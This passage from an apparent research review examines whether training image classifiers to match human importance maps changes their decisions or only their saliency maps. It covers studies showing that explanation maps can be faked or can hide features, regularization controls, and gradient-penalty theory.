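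The sum is zero everywhere on the surface, so $F$ equals $f$ there. But the slope of $F$ in the direction $v_k$ is $h_k$, which matches the target. A standard technique from differential geometry then blends these local functions into one smooth function without changing the values or slopes on the surface. The $d$ slopes along the surface remain those of $f$ and may differ from the target. Anders and colleagues scale both maps so that no entry exceeds 0.5 in size. Each of these $d$ entries then adds at most 1 to the sum of squares and the others add nothing, which gives the bound $d/D$.

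The bound can be easy to meet. If images of 10,000 pixels lay on a 100-dimensional manifold, the bound would be 0.01. A target map with a value of 0.5 in 2% of its pixels and 0 elsewhere has a mean square of 0.005, so an all-black map would also meet the bound. Human importance maps may well be similar, since they leave much of the picture dark. The more useful part of the result is that $D - d$ of the slopes are free, however small or large the target.

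The theorem holds for any smooth output, including the difference between two logits, which adding the same amount to both cannot change. Networks that agree only on photographs can give different outputs when a photograph is changed too slightly to see, and their gradients can differ too.

### A loan classifier with a spare feature

Anders and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income. Its logistic regression gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. A man with an income of 1, in the units of the example, has a score of 1.0 and a 73% chance of the favourable outcome. A woman with the same income has a score of −0.8 and a 31% chance. The gradient map consists of the weights, so it shows the discrimination.

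The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. For every real applicant, $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes} = 0$, so the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision:

$$0.9\,\text{gender} + 400.1\,\text{income} - 1000\,\text{taxes}$$

With an income of 1, taxes are 0.4 and the two financial terms sum to 0.1, as before. A woman still has a 31% chance, but the map now shows two enormous financial weights beside a tiny one for gender.

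The new map is accurate in the sense that the score would jump if income rose while taxes stayed the same. But no such applicant exists, and gender still matters as much as before for real applicants. A test that blanked out income and left taxes in place would also make income look decisive, because it would create an impossible applicant.

Anders and colleagues propose repairing the map by projecting it onto the manifold, which keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the manifold. Two networks that agree everywhere on the manifold must have the same slopes along it, so their projected maps are identical. In the loan example, the projection allows income and taxes to change only together, in the ratio 1 to 0.4. Both the original and the doctored weights then become about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes.

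Nobody knows the manifold for photographs, so researchers have to estimate it. Anders and colleagues either fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set or trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them. The autoencoder method took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They describe the same estimate for ImageNet as computationally demanding and difficult.

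Projection also leaves the shared shift in place, because adding $10o - 2b$ to a logit changes its value on real pictures and therefore its slope along the manifold. Excluding both tricks would require taking the gradient of a logit difference or a probability and then projecting it.

Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers to have false maps. Starting from an ordinary network $f$, they trained $\tilde f$ with the loss

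$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x} \left\| f(x) - \tilde f(x) \right\|^2 + \gamma \sum_{x} \left\| h_{\tilde f}(x) - h \right\|^2$$

where $h_{\tilde f}(x)$ is the new network's map and $h$ a target in the shape of the number 42. The first term holds the outputs in place and the second pulls the maps towards the target. Because the outputs here are those before the softmax, the first term also penalizes a shared shift.

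Anders and colleagues used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR10. On test images, the structural similarity between map and target was around 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the mean squared change in the probabilities was about 0.001. After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked very similar, which suggests that the training had mostly used directions off the manifold, as the theory predicts. They had far less success when they trained a network to falsify the projected maps directly.

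### Hiding a feature by flattening its slope

A gradient map can also fail to show that a model depends on a feature with only a few possible values. Suppose gender is coded as $x = 1$ for men and $x = -1$ for women. The function $(3x - x^3)/2$ then equals 1 for men and −1 for women, so its output depends completely on gender. But its slope, $(3 - 3x^2)/2$, is zero at both values, so the gradient map gives gender no importance.

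In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues trained networks to hide features in roughly this way. They took networks that predicted outcomes such as income or credit risk from personal data, and trained them further with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to one sensitive feature. When they did this for gender on a census dataset, its average importance rank fell from about 4th to between 11th and 12th, measured by gradients multiplied by the input, and it also fell under five other explanation methods.

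The altered networks were about as accurate as the originals and more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, most likely because they still used the feature. A shared shift can't explain the result, because Dimanov and colleagues penalized the gradient of the loss, in which the shift cancels.

Dimanov and colleagues used a penalty very similar to the one that Ross and colleagues used on Decoy MNIST, where accuracy recovered when the grey squares became useless. Ross and colleagues' penalty removed the dependence on the squares, but Dimanov and colleagues' seems to have concealed the dependence on the sensitive feature. Dimanov and colleagues applied a fairly weak penalty to networks that already relied on the feature, whereas Ross and colleagues applied a strong one during the main training. The data also differed. The strokes of a digit are enough to classify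 it, so a network lost nothing by giving up the squares, but the other columns of the personal data could not fully replace the sensitive one. Training may be more likely to conceal a dependence when giving it up would reduce accuracy.

### Fine-tuning ImageNet networks to show false maps

For networks of the size used in harmonization, the main evidence comes from Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers with

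$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_F$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is cross-entropy and $\mathcal{L}_F$ rewards a false map. Apart from the weight decay, the harmonizer loss has the same form. The difference lies in what each asks the map to look like.

Heo and colleagues tried four kinds of fooling:

- Location fooling pulls every map towards a fixed frame around the edge of the picture.
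- Top-k fooling lowers the scores of the pixels that the original map ranked highest.
- Centre-mass fooling moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position.
- Active fooling swaps the maps for two classes, African elephant and firetruck, in composite pictures that contain both.

They aimed each kind of fooling at Grad-CAM or at layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. They counted a map as fooled if its distance from the goal fell within a threshold, chosen by comparing distances with how the maps looked. The table gives the success rate, measured on 10,000 validation images or, for active fooling, 200 composites, and then the top-1 accuracy on the full validation set. Active fooling has two success rates, one for elephant and one for firetruck.

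| Fooling and target method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | accuracy 72.4% | accuracy 76.1% | accuracy 74.4% |
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89.2%; 71.5% | 97.3%; 74.2% | 81.8%; 73.7% |
| Location, LRP | 87.5%; 71.8% | 83.2%; 73.0% | 26.6%; 72.5% |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96.0%; 72.1% | 99.9%; 74.7% | 98.3%; 73.1% |
| Top-k, LRP | 96.3%; 71.6% | 61.5%; 73.7% | 53.8%; 72.3% |
| Centre-mass, Grad-CAM | 81.0%; 70.6% | 67.3%; 74.7% | 72.7%; 72.4% |
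| Centre-mass, LRP | 99.9%; 70.4% | 63.3%; 73.4% | 51.9%; 72.8% |
| Active, Grad-CAM | 1.0 and 70.0%; 71.2% | 76.0 and 87.5%; 75.9% | 4.0 and 0.0%; 71.7% |
| Active, LRP | 94.5 and 95.0%; 71.3% | 34.0 and 31.5%; 74.7% | 0.0 and 0.0%; 71.9% |

Location fooling of Grad-CAM on ResNet50 is a typical success. The map moved to the frame in 97.3% of validation images, and top-1 accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.2%. The network was not trained on the validation images, so it had learned a general rule for producing false maps. The 1.9-point drop is about 950 of the 50,000 validation images, so the predictions changed somewhat, but far less than the maps did.

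The fooling did not always work. On DenseNet121, location fooling of LRP succeeded for only 26.6% of images, and active fooling failed almost completely. Heo and colleagues suspect this is linked to the network's complexity, but add that their threshold may have been too strict, because some DenseNet121 maps did look partly swapped. The failures show that a network with the same accuracy and a chosen map can be hard to reach by fine-tuning, even if the theorems allow for one. Successful fooling also varied widely in how far it transferred to explanation methods that the loss had not targeted.

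SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with different random noise, was harder to fool. Heo and colleagues used location fooling on the plain gradients of VGG19 and tracked its SmoothGrad maps during training. By the time these maps looked convincingly false, the network had lost about 10% of its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among its five best guesses). A plain gradient is the slope at one point, so a network can change it by altering its output only very close to that point. To change the SmoothGrad average, the network has to alter its output throughout the surrounding neighbourhood. Agreement between human maps and SmoothGrad maps is therefore somewhat better evidence of a change in how the network decides than agreement with plain gradients.

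Training for robustness did not prevent the fooling. Heo and colleagues first trained a ResNet50 on adversarially altures images, then applied location fooling to its Grad-CAM maps while continuing the adversarial training. The highlighting moved to the frame, and accuracy held up on both ordinary and attacked images.

Later work has moved beyond saliency maps. For instance, in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) used the same kind of fine-tuning to falsify images that researchers use to see what a unit inside a network responds to.

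### Did the altered networks still use the same regions?

Stable accuracy doesn't prove that only the map changed, because a network could switch from relying on faces to relying on legs and make about as many mistakes as before. Heo and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and they ran a perturbation test on one of their networks, a DenseNet121 trained with top-k fooling of Grad-CAM.

The test destroys parts of an image in a chosen order and tracks how fast the prediction gets worse. The prediction worsens quickly if the order starts with the regions the network depends on most. Heo and colleagues tested the original and the altered network on 10,000 validation images, perturbing them in three orders: by the original network's map, by the altered network's map, and at random.

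When the order came from the original map, the two networks deteriorated almost identically. When it came from the altered map, both deteriorated more slowly than with a random order. So the altered network still depended on the regions that the original map had marked, and its own map marked regions that mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

This is direct evidence that fine-tuning can change a network's saliency map while leaving what the network relies on largely the same. But it covers only one network and one kind of fooling, and the curves are averages, which could hide changes on individual images. Such tests also generally have the problem that perturbed images look unnatural, but that affects both networks and can't easily explain why their curves match.

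The same comparison would work for human maps. If harmonization changed only the map, hiding regions in the order of an ordinary network's map would hurt the harmonized network as much as the ordinary one, and the human-looking map would predict the damage less well. If harmonization changed the strategy, the human-looking map should predict the damage better.

### Would ordinary training find such a network?

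Those who think training changes the network's strategy can accept all of these results and still object that, although a network can have a human-looking map and an unchanged strategy, training on ClickMe maps may not produce one. Srinivas and Fleuret raise the same issue as a puzzle about ordinary networks. The classification loss allows logit gradients to be arbitrary, yet in practice they have a clear structure and often seem to mark sensible parts of the picture. Training evidently favours some of the permitted gradients over others.

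Their proposed explanation starts from the fact that we can read each logit as an unnormalized log-density, a score for how typical the image is of its class. The gradient of the "dog" logit then points towards images that are more typical of dogs. On this reading, the gradients have structure because the network has learned, as a by-product, what images of each class look like.

To test it, Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They trained the first normally, improved the match between these implicit densities and the real images in the second, worsened it in the third, and only penalized large gradients in the fourth. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important and measured accuracy, which should stay high if the map is right. The third version did worst. The second and fourth did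 best, and their gradients even identified the first network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did.

That last result makes it harder to read a gradient map as a description of one network's decisions, since maps from other networks worked better. It suggests that logit gradients carry considerable information about the images themselves. A map could then mark a dog's face because faces are typical of dog pictures, whether or not the network needs the face to tell a dog from a wolf. This reading fits Chang Ortega and colleagues' finding that agreement with ClickMe peaked in networks trained partly to model the images. Srinivas and Fleuret do not claim to have explained why ordinary training leads to such gradients.

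The fooling experiments partly answer the objection, because Heo, Anders, Dimanov and their colleagues found their networks by ordinary gradient descent. But their target maps had little to do with the evidence in the image. The frame of a photograph rarely indicates what is in the middle, so a network can usually stay accurate and highlight the frame only if its map stops reflecting how it decides. A network trained on human importance maps can instead satisfy both losses by using the features that people marked.

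Human maps are also harder to fake than a frame, which is the same for every picture. To match ClickMe maps on new photographs, as the networks of Fel and colleagues did, a network has to find the part of each one that people consider important, such as a face or the blade of a shovel. (Using the average ClickMe map for every photograph gives part of the score and had given a higher score than ordinary networks, but the harmonized vision transformer scored far above those networks.) A network that can already find the face would need only a small further change to use it in its decision.

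However, nothing in the task loss makes the network take that further step. If the map term acts on logit gradients, the network can put its face detector into the shared shift, where the cross-entropy neither rewards nor penalizes it. In a simple case, the map term even prefers this. Let a two-class linear network have logits $s + d$ and $s - d$, so that $s$ is the shared part and only $d$ affects the decision. Let $s_o$ and $d_o$ be the slopes of these parts at the object pixel, and suppose that people marked the object in both classes, so that the loss asks each class's logit to have slope $T$ there. With one picture of each class, the map loss at this pixel is

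$$(s_o + d_o - T)^2 + (s_o - d_o - T)^2 = 2(s_o - T)^2 + 2d_o^2$$

The loss is smallest when $s_o = T$ and $d_o = 0$. The whole human-looking slope is then in the shared part, and the loss penalizes the network for using the object to tell the classes apart.

Unlike a linear model, a deep network can have different slopes for different pictures. In a photograph of a dog, strengthening the dog's face can raise the score for "dog" relative to "cat", and in a photograph of a cat, strengthening the cat's face can do the opposite. Both maps are then correct, and both faces affect the decision. The linear case therefore doesn't predict what harmonization does to a vision transformer, but it does show that we can't assume the map loss favours a solution in which the network uses the features its maps highlight.

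How much using the face lowers the cross-entropy depends on what else predicts the label. If the lawn already gives the right answer on nearly every training image, the loss is close to its minimum, and adding the face to the decision lowers it very little. Shortcuts do the most harm in this situation, and the classification loss also does the least to connect the map to the decision. On images where the lawn points to the wrong label, using the face lowers the loss appreciably, and ImageNet contains many such images.

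The accuracy figures rule out the purest version of this view. A shared shift leaves every prediction unchanged, and a function that differs only off the manifold leaves every prediction on real photographs unchanged, so neither can make a network more accurate. Heo and colleagues' fooled networks all lost accuracy, by between 0.2 and 3.1 points, but the harmonized vision transformer gained about 4% on ImageNet. Part of that gain may come from the training recipe, but if any of it comes from the map loss, harmonization changed the predictions as well as the maps. We can't tell from the gain alone whether the network began to use what people use, or whether a constraint on its gradients would have helped it whatever the maps contained.

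## The view that the benefit comes from regularization

Regularization is anything in training, such as weight decay, that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. A loss on saliency maps can also have this effect, since it rules out many functions that would fit the labels. On the third view, the network's behaviour improves because of this effect, so training on meaningless maps should work about as well as training on human ones.

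### Training on inverted and random maps

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this on visual question answering (VQA), where a network picks an answer to a question about a picture. In their main dataset, VQA-CPv2, the shortcut is to guess the answer from the question's wording. A network that learns this shortcut does badly on the test set, because "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set.

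They retested two methods, HINT and SCR, meant to make networks use the picture. Both split the picture into regions and take the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to each region's features. HINT penalizes a network for ranking the regions differently than people do. SCR penalizes it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more.

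Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned UpDn, a trained network, with human importance scores, with inverted scores (one minus the human score), and with random scores, either fixed or redrawn every epoch. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs, on the VQA-CPv2 test set and on the validation set of VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and validation.

| Scores used in fine-tuning | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
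|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

Every version gained 8 or 9 points on VQA-CPv2, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Even the inverted scores, which direct the network to regions that people ignored, worked as well as the human scores.

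Shrestha and colleagues suggest that the methods help the network forget which answers are common. This would explain why accuracy fell on VQAv2, where knowing the common answers is useful, and why HINT with human scores lowered accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 training set from 84.0% to 73.9%. To test the idea, they dropped the maps and added a penalty that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one:

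$$L = \text{BCE}(P, A) + \lambda\, \text{BCE}(P, 0)$$

Here $P$ contains the network's scores for all possible answers, and $A$ contains the correct scores. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training examples gave 48.9% accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test set, about the same as HINT and SCR.

The reason this works is not obvious. Suppose an answer is correct for a share $q$ of the questions that look alike to the network. The best score for that answer is $q$ without the penalty and $q/(1+\lambda)$ with it. All scores shrink by the same factor, so a network that reached this optimum would still rank the answers in the same order. The improvement must therefore depend on how the network changes during a short fine-tuning run, or on what it cannot fit.

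The results also varied by question type, which the overall accuracies don't show. Nearly all the improvement came from yes/no questions, where SCR reached 74.7% with fixed random scores and 70.3% with human scores. On open-ended questions, which exclude yes/no and number questions, it reached 45.1% with random scores and 48.0% with human scores. The human scores may have helped where the picture mattered more, although Shrestha and colleagues don't report significance tests by question type.

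A bigger limitation is that the networks barely learned the human scores. With HINT, training on human scores raised the rank correlation between the network's sensitivities and those scores from 0.01 to only 0.10, and training on random scores raised it to 0.05. With SCR, the correlation was 0.03 after training on human scores and 0.06 after training on inverted ones. By comparison, the harmonized vision transformer reached about 0.48 on ClickMe, though for a different task and kind of map. The experiment shows that a map loss can improve accuracy without useful maps, but it doesn't test whether human maps help a network that learns to match them.

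### Smaller gradients as a possible mechanism

In a review of this research on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Quintin guesses that random maps help by penalizing the size of the network's input gradients, which makes its output smoother. He offers no experiment to support this, and Shrestha and colleagues do not report the size of the gradients.

A short calculation shows how it could work. Let $g$ be a network's gradient map and $r$ a random map with mean $m$, redrawn at every step. The average squared distance between them is

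$$E\|g - r\|^2 = \|g - m\|^2 + E\|r - m\|^2$$

The network can't affect the last term, so on average the loss pulls its gradients towards $m$. If $m$ is zero, the loss is a penalty on large gradients.

HINT compares rankings instead of distances, but with random rankings the network can also lower its penalty by making all its sensitivities small. Suppose the penalty for ordering two regions wrongly is the difference between their sensitivities, $a$ and $b$. Against a random ranking, the network gets the order wrong half the time, so the average penalty is $|a-b|/2$, which shrinks as the sensitivities do.

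With the neural harmonizer, however, shrinking every gradient can't lower the map loss, because Fel and colleagues standardize the maps. If the harmonizer's benefits come from regularization, the mechanism must be something else. One candidate, also a conjecture, is the Gaussian pyramid. At the pyramid's coarse levels, a network matches the human map better if the gradients of neighbouring pixels agree, which could discourage it from using very fine patterns.

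### VisFIS and the case for correct maps

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied to Shrestha and colleagues with a method that improved accuracy only when the maps were right. It also splits pictures into regions, and it hides a region by replacing its feature values with −1. VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary classification loss:

- Sufficiency: the network should answer correctly when only the important regions are visible.
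- Uncertainty: it should give all answers equal probability when only the unimportant regions are visible.
- Invariance: its saliency scores for unimportant regions should be zero.
- Alignment: its saliency scores should have a high cosine similarity with the human scores, which means that the pattern counts and the overall size doesn't.

Ying and colleagues trained UpDn on three datasets and tested it on questions with a different mix of types than in training. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects, and GQA derives the relevant objects from the program that generated each question. Only the maps in VQA-HAT come directly from people, who used a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred picture they needed to answer the question. The table gives accuracy in percent on the shifted test sets.

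| Dataset | Labels only | VisFIS | VisFIS with random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | 36.8 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| GQA | 31.8 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| VQA-HAT | 28.8 | 31.2 | 27.5 |

VisFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets, while random maps lowered it below what training on labels alone achieved. A general regularizing effect can't explain this. HINT and SCR mostly failed to beat training without maps, which fits what Shrestha and colleagues had found. The experiments also differed in ways that could matter. Shrestha and colleagues briefly fine-tuned trained networks, and HINT had human maps for only 9% of the data. Ying and colleagues trained UpDn from scratch with maps for most of the data.

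But only two of the four objectives act on saliency maps. The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives hide regions and directly train the network's answers to the altered pictures. To find out which objectives need correct maps, Ying and colleagues gave random maps to one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI:

| Objective given random maps | Accuracy on the shifted test set |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8% |
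| Sufficiency | 36.7% |
| Uncertainty | 41.9% |
| Invariance | 44.2% |
| Alignment | 39.6% |

For the invariance objective, randomly chosen regions worked as well as the truly unimportant ones, as the regularization view predicts. For the alignment objective, which is the closest to the harmonizer, random maps lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Part of that drop may come from the harm of training on a wrong map rather than from losing the benefit of a right one. A run with the other three objectives and no alignment would separate the two effects, but Ying and colleagues do not report one. Used on its own, however, the alignment objective raised accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%.

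Ying and colleagues took the gradients of logits, so a shift shared by all the logits could have satisfied the alignment objective without changing the network's answers. But accuracy rose, so the training must have changed the answers as well as the map. This result and the earlier bird experiment by Rao and colleagues, in which guiding a network towards the bird or the background had opposite effects, are good evidence that the content of the maps can matter. However, the maps in these experiments did not record which parts of an object people find most useful.

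### Plausible maps and correct answers

If training on human importance maps helps by making a network reason as people do, networks with more plausible saliency maps should answer more accurately. Across the networks that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. The full VisFIS method gave the highest accuracy, but its saliency maps had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the correct regions, lower than the 0.29 for the network trained on labels alone.

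They then examined about four million predictions and sorted them by how faithful each map was. A map counted as faithful if the network stayed confident when it saw only the highest-scoring regions, or lost confidence when those regions were hidden. Among highly faithful maps, the network was correct about 90% of the time when the map was most plausible and about 12.5% of the time when it was least plausible. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

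However, as Ying and colleagues point out, the result is a correlation across predictions. An easy question could produce both a correct answer and a good map, so the finding doesn't establish that training a map to look plausible makes the map faithful or the answer correct.

The same experiments show why tests with hidden regions also need a control. When only the important regions were visible, a network trained on labels alone answered 48.8% of the questions correctly. Adding the sufficiency objective raised this to 76.9%, but hiding random regions during training instead raised it to 73.6%. Most of the improvement seems to come from training on incomplete images, with the choice of regions adding only about 3 points.

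### Changing maps without human maps

Training can also make maps look better without any human maps. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, computed a network's gradients during training, replaced the pixels with the lowest gradients by random values, and trained the network to give nearly the same output for the altered image. For an image $x$ and its altered copy $\tilde{x}$, the loss is

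$$L = L_{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are. The network learns to ignore small changes in pixels that already had little effect on it. Its maps became sparser, and in photographs they mostly highlighted the object. Ismail and colleagues write that their method may be seen as regularization.

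On handwritten digits, they replaced pixels with the black of the background, starting with the highest-scoring ones. With every saliency method they tried, accuracy fell faster for the network trained with the new method than for an ordinary one. They take this as a sign of better maps, but the test compares two different networks, so accuracy may have fallen faster just because the new one depends on fewer pixels.

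The method also cannot detect shortcuts. If the lawn has high gradients early in training, the network keeps relying on the lawn and may learn to ignore the dog. When Ying and colleagues tried the method on CLEVR-XAI, accuracy on the shifted test set rose by only 0.9 points, and the maps agreed less with the correct regions than before.

More recent work changes maps by making networks resistant to small changes in the image. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added layer that blurs the network's internal feature maps. They explain the stability of the maps with a one-layer network, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, whose gradient map is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. When the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, the map changes by at most

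$$\sup|H''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

so the map is steadier when the function $H$ bends less and the weights are smaller. In this simple network, however, the map always has the same pattern, $w$. The formula therefore explains why maps become steadier, but not why they would move onto an object.

Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three datasets that Bhusal and colleagues used. They also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate maps from two of the datasets. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students' trust in the network's classification averaged 2.0 with maps from ordinary training and 3.1 with maps from adversarial training, with or without the added blurring. When the students saw the three maps side by side, 58% found the one from the network with blurring the easiest to understand.

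However, these networks were less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% with adversarial training and to 80.8% with the added blurring. On ten ImageNet categories, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8% and 66.6%, respectively. Regularization can therefore produce maps that people prefer while making predictions less accurate. If regularization explains the harmonizer's higher accuracy, it must be a gentler or different kind of regularization.

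### Centre bias and control maps

The harmonizer could also have benefited from a very simple property of the human ClickMe maps, their centre bias, which means that their high values tend to lie near the middle of the picture. Fel and colleagues attribute this bias mainly to where objects appear in ImageNet photographs. It helps explain why only 42 of the 84 existing networks matched individual ClickMe maps better than the average map did.

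A network could therefore learn from ClickMe to favour the middle of the picture and ignore the edges, which often show background. This would be a real change in strategy and might well improve accuracy, but it wouldn't depend on people marking the features of each object, such as a dog's face. The harmonized vision transformer's maps matched people's maps far better than the average map did, so they reflect more than a preference for the middle, but that preference alone could still explain the accuracy gain.

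Separating these explanations requires training the same network with the same recipe on control maps:

| Control | What it keeps | What it would mean if it worked as well as ClickMe maps |
|---|---|---|
| ClickMe maps shuffled between images | Centre bias and the typical size and shape of marked regions | Matching each map to its own image adds nothing |
| The average ClickMe map for every image | Centre bias | Favouring the middle is enough |
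| Random maps | The presence of a map loss | The content of the maps adds nothing |
| A penalty on the size of the gradients, with no maps | A restraint on the gradients | Smoothing the network is enough |

Fel and colleagues report none of these controls in the paper or its appendices. They used the average map to evaluate networks, but not to train one. Their runs of ResNet50 and VGG16 without the map loss show only what the map loss as a whole adds. The shuffled-map control in the earlier study of human fixations is evidence that matched maps help improve saliency maps, but it doesn't settle whether they are needed for better predictions.

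How the maps are shuffled affects what the control tests. If they are reassigned every epoch, the calculation for random maps applies again, and a squared loss pulls the network towards the average map. Shuffling then tests almost the same thing as the centre map. If each image keeps the same wrong map throughout training, the variety of the maps is preserved, but the network might memorize the pairs. Shuffling only within a category would be a stricter test, because a map from another dog photograph still carries information about where dogs' faces tend to be.

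The gradient penalty is the hardest to match in strength. Giving both losses the same coefficient would not make them equally strong, because the penalty depends on the size of the gradients and the harmonizer's map loss does not. Researchers could tune each method separately for the best validation accuracy, which gives the regularization view its best chance of explaining the accuracy gain. Alternatively, they could adjust the penalty until it changes the weights by about as much per training step as the map loss does, which comes closer to matching their strength.

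## Whether matching one map on the training images constrains the rest of the function

A map-alignment loss compares a network's map with the human map only on the training images, using one explanation method. A good match there may be weak evidence of how the network responds to much larger changes to an image, such as removing a lawn.

### A tiny gradient and a large effect

Suppose a feature $b$ equals 1 when a photograph shows a lawn and −1 when it doesn't, and a network's output depends on it through

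$$f(b) = \tanh(5b)$$

The function tanh, a standard component of neural networks, is an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1 and −1. At $b = 1$ and $b = −1$, the only values that occur in photographs, the gradient is about 0.0009. A penalty on the squared gradient is then below one millionth, and even multiplied by 1,000, the coefficient Ross and colleagues mostly used, it adds less than 0.001 to the loss. Yet flipping $b$ from 1 to −1 changes the output by about 2, nearly its whole range. The function is steep only around $b = 0$, where there are no training images.

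Replacing the 5 with a weight $k$ that training can adjust shows how a network might get there. The gradient at $b = \pm 1$ is then $k(1 - \tanh^2 k)$:

| Weight $k$ | Gradient at $b = \pm 1$ | Change in output when $b$ flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 0.77 | 0.45 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 2.00 |

The gradient is largest at a weight of about 0.77. Gradient descent on the penalty alone shrinks any weight below that and increases any weight above it. So the penalty can either remove a dependence on the lawn or hide it, depending on how strong the dependence is when the penalty is first applied. This may help explain why the penalty removed the dependence on a shortcut for Ross and colleagues but seems to have hidden one for Dimanov and colleagues, who started from networks that were already trained.

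However, adding the penalty late doesn't always lead to concealment. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, trained networks on digits with the grey decoy squares for 50 epochs, until the networks relied on the squares, and then added Ross's penalty. Accuracy on test images with random squares dropped sharply at first and then recovered.

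### Flat at the training images and curved between them

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) studies how much a zero gradient at the training images constrains a function elsewhere. Its theorem concerns functions of two inputs, a useful feature $x_1$ and a shortcut $x_2$. The function is fitted with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that starts from a probability distribution over smooth functions and updates it with data. A length scale sets how far an input must move before the function can change much. Let $s$ be the average of $1/(\text{length scale})^2$ that the method assumes before seeing data, so a small $s$ means it assumes a very smooth function.

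They then add the information that the slope in $x_2$ is exactly zero at every training point, which is what a perfectly successful gradient penalty would achieve. Their theorem states that moving the shortcut by $\delta$ still changes the fitted function:

$$f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2) \;\ge\; 2\delta s\,\Theta\!\left(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "of the order of". The right-hand side shrinks only if $\delta$ or $s$ shrinks, so a function that ignores the shortcut everywhere must be very smooth.

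This is better read as an argument about scale than as a strict guarantee. The proof assumes that $\delta$ is small compared with the distance to the training points and replaces one exact expression with an approximation. The constants hidden in $\Theta$ depend on the data and could be negative. The result is also a lower bound, so a small $s$ makes it possible, but not certain, that the function ignores the shortcut.

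Smoothness helps because it limits how much a function can change between the training values. Suppose a function has zero slope at $b = 1$ and at $b = -1$, and its second derivative never exceeds $M$ in size. It can then change by at most $M/2$ between 1 and 0, and by at most $M/2$ between 0 and −1, so flipping $b$ changes it by at most $M$. The second derivative of $\tanh(5b)$ reaches about 19, so this bound easily allows a change of 2. If training kept $M$ below 0.1, a function with zero slope at both training values would hardly depend on the lawn.

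But smoothing also affects useful features. Heo, Piratla and colleagues point out that developers cannot set a deep network's smoothness separately for each feature. They can only smooth the whole function, for example through weight decay, so a network that responds weakly to the lawn because of smoothing will also respond weakly to the dog.

Most current image networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. A single ReLU doesn't level off at high values, but two of them together can:

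$$f(b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(b + \tfrac12\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(b - \tfrac12\right)$$

At $b = 1$ both units are active and their slopes of 1 and −1 cancel, and at $b = -1$ both are inactive, so the gradient is zero at both values. But the output is 1 at $b = 1$ and 0 at $b = -1$. Heo, Piratla and colleagues analyse two-layer ReLU networks in general and find that the same thing can happen. The units that are active at a training image can cancel each other's slopes there, but a larger change to the input switches some units on and others off, which breaks the cancellation. How far the output can then move depends on the size of the change and of the network's weights.

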